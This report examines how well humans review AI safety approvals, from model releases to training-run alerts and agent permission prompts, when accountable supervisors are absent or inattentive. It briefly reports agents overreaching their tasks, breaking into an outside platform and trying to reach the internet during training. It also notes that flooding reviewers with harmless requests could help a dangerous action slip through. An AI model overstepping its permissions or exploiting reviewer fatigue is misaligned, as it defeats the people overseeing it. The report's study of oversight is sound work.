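# Human Review of AI Safety Approvals When Accountable Supervisors Are Absent

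## What an AI safety approval is and who answers for it

An AI safety approval, or "sign-off", is a recorded human decision that lets an AI release, a training or evaluation run, or a single action by an AI agent go ahead on safety grounds. Training produces a model, an evaluation run tests what the model can do, and an agent is a model that uses software tools and takes many steps on its own. The decision must be made on safety grounds to count, so a manager who clears a launch because the advertising is ready has not given a safety approval.

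An AI safety approval involves a reviewer, who examines the case and approves or refuses it, and an accountable supervisor, who must answer for the approval and can require the reviewer to justify it. A colleague who asks the reviewer hard questions but bears no consequences if the release goes wrong is not an accountable supervisor, and neither is a director who could lose her job over a disaster but has no right to see how the reviewer reached the decision.

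The same person can be the reviewer for one decision and the accountable supervisor for another. A chief executive who approves a release is its reviewer. She is also the accountable supervisor of the staff who wrote the risk assessment, since she can send it back and ask why. It is harder to say who can do the same to her, but it is usually the board, provided the board hears of the decision.

Reviewers often have to decide whether to give an approval when no accountable supervisor is present, named or informed. Alerts arrive at night, AI agents trigger permission requests many times a day, and companies reorganise the teams that used to sign approvals. The questions are whether reviewers check less carefully in these cases, why, and which arrangements prevent it.

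### Three kinds of approval

The most formal kind of approval is for releasing a model. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026). A release can also be internal, so a model can need approval long before any customer sees it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (its own employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

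Letting a training run start or continue is a less visible kind of approval. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had delayed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pre-training is the first phase of training, and according to the report, the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety and security before starting it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

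Each new warning about a run requires a new decision about whether to continue it. OpenAI adopted a rule for this decision in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the steps. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive it and must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Whoever rules that the alert is false has approved continuing the run, whatever OpenAI calls the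 decision.

The third kind is the permission prompt, a request to approve one action before it runs. It is the smallest in scale and probably by far the most common. For example, a coding agent about to delete a directory on a shared server shows the developer the command and waits for a click on "allow" or "refuse". The stakes depend on what the agent can reach. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's employees can give models access to the wider internet, the company's Slack, its code repositories and its internal infrastructure. A careless click inside a laboratory could therefore do more damage than the same click at home.

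Reviewers in these cases have very different amounts of information and time. A launch forum can have a long file and time to read it. The people who answer an alert have a log and half an hour. The developer at the prompt has one line of code and wants to get on with her work. An accountable supervisor is also easier to find for a launch than for a command approved at a prompt, because a launch has a place in the company's hierarchy, while few managers ever learn which commands their staff allowed.

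### The written rules at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for severe risks from their models. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it remained the foundation of the company's approach. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the document, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The responsibility update already mentioned and Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* give more detail on the roles of Google's committees.

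| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts who draft the risk report, colleagues who criticise it, usually some outsiders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | OpenAI Leadership | The Safety and Security Committee of the board |
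| Google | The Responsibility and Safety Council, among others | The Launch Review forum, for model releases | The AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors works alongside the launch forums |

The table's columns look alike, but they do not show timing. At Anthropic, the approval applies to a Risk Report, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do with the models. They then share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects part of the board. So the people who could hold these two officers to account normally learn of an approval after it has been made. The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. If the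 case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers impose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of an earlier version of the policy, lists this requirement among Anthropic's additional commitments for special cases.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic issues Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model, so many individual decisions fall between reports. If it starts using certain powerful models internally during that time, it must answer for the decision in the next report, which may come months later, by explaining how it decided and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

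External review also happens late. Anthropic must obtain at least one external review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to have the review done before the board reads the report but does not yet require this.

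It is unclear whether the duty of external review currently applies. "Highly capable" refers to a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. One day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The duty applies to models, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on interpreting the policy. That officer is also one of the two people whose approval the external reviewers would examine. However, the Trust can request an external review whatever the officer concludes.

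The Anthropic policy does not provide for a deputy when the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer is absent. It also has no procedure for decisions that cannot wait and no rule for resolving a disagreement between the two officials. Anthropic may well have internal arrangements for all of this, but the public text does not require them. Staff can bypass a supervisor who fails by reporting suspected breaches anonymously, and if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one of the possible recipients must sit on the board.

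OpenAI separates advice from decision more sharply. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reads the reports on a model and its safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and recommends to leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, sits above both and covers safety and security practices across OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

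Two changes in 2026 make it harder to tell who does what in practice. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that in August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and spread the duties over other groups. This does not necessarily mean that any duty lost its owner. In November, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its judgments at each stage of a model's life "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The post is not a formal rule, and "may" could be loose drafting, but taken literally the word leaves open which approvals reach the group at all.

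For urgent cases, OpenAI has the half-hour rule for runs and a system for enforcing a refusal. According to IT之家, this system, named Control Room, can cut off further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. There is some evidence that people answer the alerts, though it comes from a single incident that OpenAI chose to publish. When a model under training reached the live internet in September, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

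Under the half-hour rule, the teams pause the run when in doubt. It is less clear what happens if nobody responds. In Help Net Security's account, people in three teams are responsible for pausing the run, so it would presumably continue if none of them responded. If software automatically stopped the run after 30 minutes without a response, silence would count as a refusal. OpenAI may have such a mechanism, but the reported rule does not include one.

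At Google, a forum decides on a release. For the most dangerous capabilities, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must also approve a safety case before general availability, according to ConductAtlas' summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. A safety case is a structured argument that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The quoted phrase identifies a type of body but no person. An outside reading, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. These descriptions don't establish whether Google has a written procedure for urgent cases or a stand-in for an absent decision-maker.

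### Three ways for a supervisor to be absent

"Absent" can mean that the supervisor is away, that the supervisor is present but does not check the approval, or that nobody ever named a supervisor.

At 22:40 on a Friday, a monitor flags a training run because the model tried to open a network connection that its sandbox, the sealed computing environment around it, should block. The engineer on call reads the log for a few minutes and thinks a badly configured test is probably the cause. She has to decide whether to let the run continue until Monday. Stopping it would leave many expensive chips idle all weekend.

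In the first version her supervisor, the head of training safety, is on a long flight. She knows his name and that he will read her note when he lands, so she can still expect questions. Until then she doesn't have his advice, and the run lacks a second person who might have refused it. The default on silence, meaning what the system does when the person who should decide does not respond, determines what happens in the meantime. If the run continues unless he objects, his absence has the same effect as an approval, whereas the company loses a weekend of computing if the run pauses.

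In the second version, the supervisor is at home when the request reaches his phone. Ten seconds later he answers with a thumbs-up, without having opened the log. The record now shows two names and looks better than in the first version, and an auditor who checked only for signatures would find it in order. But the engineer has collected thirty of these thumbs-ups since the spring, and the supervisor has never asked her how she reached a decision.

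A supervisor may also fail to check an approval because he is no longer able to. Anthropic warned in its filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work. A head of safety who opens the log but cannot follow it provides about as little oversight as one who leaves it closed, though he deserves less blame.

In the third version, the procedure requires sign-off by "safety leadership", but the team with that name was dissolved in a reorganisation and nobody has named a replacement. The engineer posts her question in a channel with forty members, and two of them reply that it looks fine to them. Neither has accepted responsibility for the decision by replying, and nobody will be assigned to ask her about it on Monday. The company will look for a responsible person only if the connection turns out to have been an escape attempt.

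The versions differ in whether anyone will ask the engineer how she decided, and whether she knows that on Friday night. In the first, someone will ask, and she knows it. In the second, someone is responsible on paper, but she has learned from experience not to expect questions from him. In the third, nobody has that responsibility. The remedies differ too. A deputy on call solves the first problem but not the second, because a deputy can approve without reading as easily as his boss can. Naming someone in the procedure solves the third, but may turn it into the second if that person is too busy to read anything.

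The company rules fit this scheme, though not always neatly. Anthropic's board and Trust count as away by design when the two officers approve an ordinary Risk Report, since they are named and hear about the approval soon afterwards. A forum or a "governance body" is harder to classify. It has a name, but internal rules determine whether any one member would have to answer for an approval. Shared supervision raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If the engineer had two supervisors, both awake and copied in, each might leave the log to the other, and neither would check it.

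### The argument

The worry behind all this can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. Careful review costs the reviewer effort.
2. How much effort she makes depends partly on whether she expects to answer for the decision.
3. An absent, unnamed or shared supervisor lowers that expectation.
4. Nothing else in safety approvals makes up the loss.

Therefore approvals become less careful when the supervisor is absent, unnamed or shared.

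The first premise matters because a review leaves little evidence of the effort behind it. If the engineer approves, the entry in the system is the same whether she spent three hours on the network log or three minutes. The "partly" in the second premise allows for other motives. She may take pride in her work or fear what the model might do, and she would keep reading for those reasons even without a supervisor. The claim is only that the prospect of having to explain herself gives her some additional motivation.

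The third premise groups together situations that are distinct in the Friday case. It could be true when nobody has named a supervisor and false when the supervisor is on a plane and will read the note tomorrow. It also concerns what the reviewer expects, which may differ from what will happen. An engineer who wrongly believes that someone will check her work has the same reason for care as one who is right.

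The fourth premise is the most sweeping, since a single adequate substitute for the supervisor would make it false. Candidates include automated monitors that catch what the reviewer missed, a requirement to explain the decision later in a published report, a rule that pauses the run in case of doubt, and the reviewer's own conscience. These may exist and help, but according to the premise, none of them restores what is lost when the supervisor is absent.

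The conclusion is that the same reviewer, given the same case, will put less effort into finding a reason to refuse when no supervisor will ask about her decision. This does not mean that absence is the main cause of careless approvals, since a reviewer at the end of a long shift may approve a dangerous run even with her supervisor present.

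## How to tell a careful approval from a rubber stamp

A signature looks the same however much effort the reviewer put in. Testing the argument about effort therefore requires judging reviews by their results, using at least two numbers.

The catch rate is the share of unsafe cases that the reviewer refuses. The false refusal rate is the share of safe cases that she refuses. Research on permission prompts uses other names for these rates, such as "catch" and "false deny" in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports misses instead, so its "false-negative rate" of 17% means a catch rate of 83%.

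A reviewer can easily improve either her catch rate or her false refusal rate by letting the other get worse. If she refuses everything, she catches every unsafe case but also refuses every safe one, and approving everything does the reverse. Rubber-stamping means approving in a way that hardly depends on whether the case is safe, so a rubber-stamper's catch rate and false refusal rate are nearly equal, though she may still refuse a case now and then.

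European data protection law makes a similar distinction. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines on people who routinely apply a machine's output "without any actual influence on the result". Under the guidelines, such a decision counts as fully automated, even though a person took part.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

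The approval rate is the share of all cases, safe and unsafe, that the reviewer approves. Any system that logs decisions can produce it, which is probably why it comes up so often in discussions of careless review.

Suppose Ruth and Tom receive the same 1,000 permission requests, 10 of which are unsafe. Ruth reads them and refuses 9 of the unsafe requests and 20 safe ones that look suspicious to her. Tom refuses 29 requests at random without reading any.

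| | Ruth | Tom, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 9 of 10 | 0.29 of 10 |
| Safe requests refused | 20 of 990 | 28.71 of 990 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 2.9% |
| False refusal rate | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Approval rate | 97.1% | 97.1% |

Tom has a 2.9% chance of refusing each of the 10 unsafe requests, so on average he would catch 0.29 of them. About three times out of four, he would finish the batch without catching any.

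If u is the share of requests that are unsafe, c the catch rate and f the false refusal rate, then:

approval rate = 1 − u × c − (1 − u) × f

When u is 1%, a reviewer who went from catching no unsafe requests to catching all of them would lower her approval rate by one percentage point. Being slightly stricter about safe requests could easily lower it more. A reviewer who never made a mistake would approve 99% of these requests, which is more than either Ruth or Tom.

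The approval rate is informative only if we know roughly how many requests were unsafe. If 100 of the 1,000 were unsafe, anyone who refused only 29 must have approved at least 71 unsafe requests. But the number of unsafe requests among real permission prompts is usually unknown, and finding it would require the same review whose quality is in doubt.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded faults

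Ruth's mistaken refusals are easier to find than her mistaken approval. She refused 29 requests, so a colleague can recheck all of them in an afternoon and see that 20 were safe. The unsafe request she missed is among 971 approvals. To find it, someone would have to review them all again, better than Ruth did, or wait until the damage shows.

Seeded faults, which are known unsafe cases placed among real ones, avoid this problem. An auditor might write 20 unsafe requests, make them look like the rest and mix them into Ruth's queue. If Ruth refuses 18, her estimated catch rate is 90%. Twenty seeded faults are enough to tell Ruth from Tom, who would rarely catch more than two, but too few to compare decent reviewers. Someone with a true catch rate of 80% would also catch 18 or more about one time in five.

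*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how airport security tests baggage screeners. The report is from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screeners whether they spotted them. Screening baggage is different work from approving AI actions, but dangers are rare in both. Even if AI developers choose not to plant faults permanently, a one-off test would show what share of the planted faults reviewers catch.

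The estimate holds only for dangers that resemble the seeds. If the auditor plants commands that delete whole databases, she learns little about how Ruth handles a subtle leak of passwords. The results also depend on which safe cases the auditor chooses. *Approve What, Exactly?* measures false refusals on near misses, harmless requests that resemble attacks, which should be harder to approve correctly than routine requests. AI models acting as approvers refused 16% of the near misses, but only about 2% once the researchers accounted for a flaw in the test material.

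A low catch rate can also have causes other than low effort. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests (45%) with a conventional permission prompt and 91 of 120 (76%) with the most informative display. Their false refusal rate also rose, from 8% to 14%, so greater general suspicion may explain a little of the gain, but most of it came from adding information to the prompt.

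Ordinary prompts often contain very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classified 290 reports and found that in 31 of them, prompts had shown users too little for an informed decision. One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but the script can contain any code, and a developer can't tell what it would do from that line, however carefully they read it. Catch rates are therefore a fair way to compare reviewers' diligence only when the reviewers see the same kinds of cases in the same form.

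### Reading time and override counts

Companies that don't plant faults often have records of how long people took and how often they disagreed with a machine.

A very short reading time can rule out a real review. The supervisor who sent the engineer a thumbs-up after ten seconds, without opening the log, cannot have checked it. A long reading time is much weaker evidence, because a file can stay open while the reader is away. What counts as short depends on the decision. The EDPS gives the example of a person who checks images of drivers. Confirming that a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law.

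A more useful check is whether a reviewer spends longer on harder cases. Someone who spends four seconds each on a command that lists files and a long script that rewrites a production database is probably reading neither. This evidence is still indirect, since a reviewer can read a script slowly and fail to understand it.

Few overrides, or decisions against a machine's recommendation, may mean that the machine is usually right, that nobody checks it, or that reviewers aren't free to disagree. The third was a problem in Poland, where public employment offices used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. An adviser in such an office could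 have read every file closely and still made no changes.

A high override count does not prove care either. If each permission request counts as the agent's recommendation to go ahead, Tom overrides the agent 29 times, as often as Ruth does.

### VioGén and the 95% figure

Spain's VioGén system shows that reviewers' agreement with a machine is hard to interpret when nobody has measured how often they catch its errors. Police use VioGén, so it bears on AI approvals only by analogy.

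When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The VioGén software weights and adds up the answers, then assigns one of five risk levels, which determines the protection she receives. The officer can raise the level but not lower it. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) found that officers left the level unchanged in 95% of cases.

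The EDPS attributes the figure to the Eticas audit, but Eticas never obtained the system's data and took the figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Spanish officials still gave a figure of about 95% in a New York Times investigation, which The Star ran as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Perhaps police behaviour hardly changed in ten years, or perhaps the officials were repeating the old number.

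Even if the 95% agreement figure is right, it doesn't show how carefully officers reviewed the cases. They could have studied every case and found the level too low in 5% of them, or skimmed the files and occasionally raised a level on a hunch. And since officers cannot lower a level, the unchanged cases include any in which they thought it was too high.

Women with low VioGén scores seem to have been killed less often than their share of the cases would suggest. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the victims (56%) had a "negligible" or "low" score, according to The Star. Those two levels held at least 87% of active cases in every year from 2015 to 2021, according to government statistics that Eticas reproduces, though the periods don't match exactly. The score therefore appears to be informative, and an officer who usually accepts it isn't necessarily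 being lazy. The 55 deaths are still failures of prediction. Someone would have to check the files for reasons a careful officer would have seen to raise the level before we could know whether they were also failures of review.

There is some evidence of carelessness apart from the 95% agreement rate. Eticas cites a 2020 work by Estévez Mendoza reporting that officers relied more heavily on the scores when the pandemic increased their workload. If the cases had not changed, this growing agreement would suggest that officers were checking less. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* credits the program with reasonable performance but reports that some officers rely on it blindly. This seems the most plausible reading, though the 95% figure doesn't show how many officers check the scores and how many accept them blindly.

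The VioGén figure lacks a baseline, the rate of agreement we would see if the score had no influence. An Anthropic experiment with 50 analysts, described in UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases*, had one. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* explains that the researchers instructed each analyst's AI agent to favour one of two reasonable options, chosen at random, in each of four decisions. Without any influence, the analysts would have agreed with the agent about half the time, but they agreed 86% of the time. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed.

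Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not an error, and the experiment cannot measure how often people catch errors. But it does distinguish the agent's influence from agreement that would have happened anyway. Police cannot assign risk scores at random to real women, but they could ask officers to record their own assessment before seeing the score, as the EDPS suggests for decisions that are not urgent.

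### Anthropic's tester study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the results of a large-scale seeded-fault test of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It also announces that "auto mode" will become the standard setting for many customers. In this mode, a classifier (an AI model that decides whether an action may run) replaces most of the prompts.

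A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

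The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
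| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In the table, the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If their mistakes had been unrelated, we would expect the testers to have caught about 16 of the 116. They may have caught fewer because the commands that looked harmless to the classifier also looked harmless to people.

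With more than a thousand testers, chance alone is unlikely to have moved the catch rate by more than about two percentage points. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result would be the same whether every tester had a 14% chance of noticing it or one tester in seven read everything and the others read nothing. These two situations need different remedies, and a company would have to plant several dangerous commands per person to find out which one it has.

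Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline accounts for few of the misses here. If they had all refused at the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved about 874. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command late may have been people who clicked quickly and so got through more prompts.

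### Approval rates in real use

According to the same announcement, customers using Claude Code for real work approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. In March, Anthropic had reported a 93% approval rate for permission prompts. It doesn't explain the difference, which may reflect a different period or group of users.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. That weakens the inference considerably, since a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97% of commands if fewer than 3% were unsafe. The comparison with plans is better evidence because it shows that users do reject some requests. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a command to run a test, and they reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such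 as wanting a different feature or a simpler design.

Users' settings are better evidence of whether they want to review each command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Across the product, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Many of these people have evidently decided that reviewing each command isn't worth their time, even if they carefully review the prompts they still see.

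Such settings also make the approval rate harder to interpret, because it covers only the requests that still reach a person. The same problem affects *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a preregistered study of agents that went beyond their task. Participants who had written rules in advance approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that still triggered a prompt, compared with 40.3% among participants who decided on each action as it came. The researchers point out that this doesn't establish that writing rules made people careless, because the rules determined which actions came up for approval.

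A false refusal rate for the testers would help more than any of these figures, but Anthropic does not report one. Without it, we can't tell whether the testers were rubber-stamping in the strict sense. The 3% of prompts that customers reject is a rough substitute, though it comes from different people doing different work. Compared with that rate, the testers' refusal of 13.6% of the dangerous commands suggests they reacted to danger at least a little. Late in a session, they refused only about 5%, which is hardly distinguishable from refusing at random. The March post does include a false refusal rate for the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff.

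Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Real sessions are more relevant evidence than a planted prompt, but users chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an average session in either mode.

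### Limits of the study and comparisons with others

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was promoting the classifier. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious they were. The outside vendor recorded the decisions, which gives some protection against biased counting but not against a favourable choice of commands.

The test environment probably lowered the catch rate. A tester who approves deleting files that belong to nobody has less to lose than a developer whose own work is at stake, and some testers may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real damage. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made testers more careful, or it may have led them to finish the coding task quickly if they assumed that speed mattered most.

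The study also compared the classifier with typical reviewers rather than careful ones. In March, when the classifier let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

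Anthropic did not vary whether a supervisor was present, which is the most important limitation for this report. The announcement mentions no group that expected to justify its approvals to anyone. The 13.6% might have been higher, or the same, if the testers had expected to justify their approvals to a supervisor.

Independent reactions have been few. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported the company's numbers without independently checking them. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison found the main conclusion convincing and agreed that constant requests for confirmation do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asked for independent confirmation of a different claim in the announcement.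 No outside group appears to have repeated the tester study.

The nearest comparisons suggest that 13.6% is unusually low. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who reviewed each action individually refused 142 of 238 overreaching actions, a catch rate of about 60%. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the catch rate was 45% even with the conventional prompt. The tasks and dangers differed, so the gap has no single obvious cause, but how often participants met an unsafe request probably contributed. Half of the requests in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* were unsafe, whereas Anthropic planted one dangerous command in a whole session, and some of its testers had already clicked through 50 prompts when it appeared.

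## Fatigue, habit and trust in the machine

A tester on her fiftieth prompt may click "allow" without reading, even with her supervisor sitting next to her. Repetition may have dulled her attention, or she may have stopped expecting danger. She may trust the agent too much, or know too little to judge the command. In the log, her approval looks the same as one from a reviewer who has noticed that nobody will ask about her approvals. We have to rule out these causes before blaming a bad approval on an absent supervisor.

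### Approval fatigue and habit

Approval fatigue is a decline in scrutiny as a reviewer handles many repeated requests. It can involve both tiredness and habit, and a break would cure only the tiredness. A developer who has approved a hundred harmless commands has learned that commands are usually harmless, and she will still believe this after she has rested.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests looked familiar. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's permission questions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Respondents could pick several descriptions of their habits, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default.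 People probably overstate their own care, so the real figures may be worse.

Many respondents also seem to ration their attention, since 76.6% check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. Skimming the rest does little harm if the dangerous requests are easy to recognise. Other users stop reviewing altogether. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports, and in 80 of these the agent's actions had been approved automatically.

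Records of actual behaviour provide similar evidence, though it is less clear than it first appears. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that someone else can check before it is added. Between the first and last tenth of the reviewers' experience, the approval rate for the agents' pull requests rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

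Habit is a plausible explanation of these figures, but the agents' code may also have improved, since developers updated the agents during the study. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would still inspect the code just as closely, so fewer comments suggest less effort. But reviewers mostly comment when they find something wrong, so better code would draw fewer comments even from someone who reads every line.

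### A model of limited attention

If every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, a request about a harmless action makes the reviewer worse at judging the next one. Turan (2026) simulates the consequences in *Oversight Has a Capacity*.

In the simulation, a program called a guard gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run without a question, and the rest go to a reviewer. A lower threshold means more questions. The reviewer's reliability r is the chance that she catches an unsafe action when the guard asks her about it:

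r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests she has received, and C is the number she can handle before her attention starts to fall. The slope s is the reliability she loses with each request beyond C, and r_min is her lowest possible reliability. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2.

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every unsafe action among her first 25 requests. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points per request, to 80% at the 35th and 50% at the 50th, until it levels off at 20% from the 65th onwards.

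Unsafe actions can get through because the guard doesn't send them for review or because a tired reviewer approves them. Sending more actions for review reduces the first kind of miss and increases the second. Suppose an action would be the 35th request, and the reviewer has an 80% chance of catching it if it is unsafe. Sending it would also push every later request back by one place. If 20 of the next 30 requests are unsafe, and each becomes two percentage points less likely to be caught, the expected loss is 0.4 catches. Sending the action is therefore worthwhile only if it has more than a 50% chance of being unsafe, because 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.4. The best review rate is the one at which an additional request would lose as many catches as it gains.

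Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions of a coding agent, 83 of which counted as unsafe:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best rate of asking | Unsafe actions let through at that rate | Unsafe actions let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, asking about all 125 actions let through about 47 of the 83 unsafe ones, while asking about only 80 let through about 35. By the same reasoning, anyone able to fill the queue with harmless requests could make a dangerous one more likely to pass.

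Hardly any of this evidence comes from people. Turan labelled the 125 actions by hand, used fixed rules and a language model to score their risk, and assumed the fatigue curve. Turan also reports that three reviewers played by language models, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict, agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. As Turan acknowledges, the main result follows from the assumption that reviewers get worse as requests pile up. If they did not get worse, asking them about every action would be best.

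The percentages therefore don't show how often a real system should ask. Two-thirds of the test actions were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use, and 52 of the 83 were actions that Turan thought a person should look at, so approving some of them might be right. The formula also makes a reviewer's reliability depend only on a request's place in the queue, but the people in Salerno and colleagues' survey say they check deletions more carefully, and a real reviewer can take a break.

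Turan's simulated reviewer also starts out perfect. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% late in it, so even when fresh they did worse than the simulated reviewer does when exhausted. The qualitative conclusion still seems right: if attention falls steeply enough with each request, asking more questions eventually makes a system less safe.

### Rare dangers

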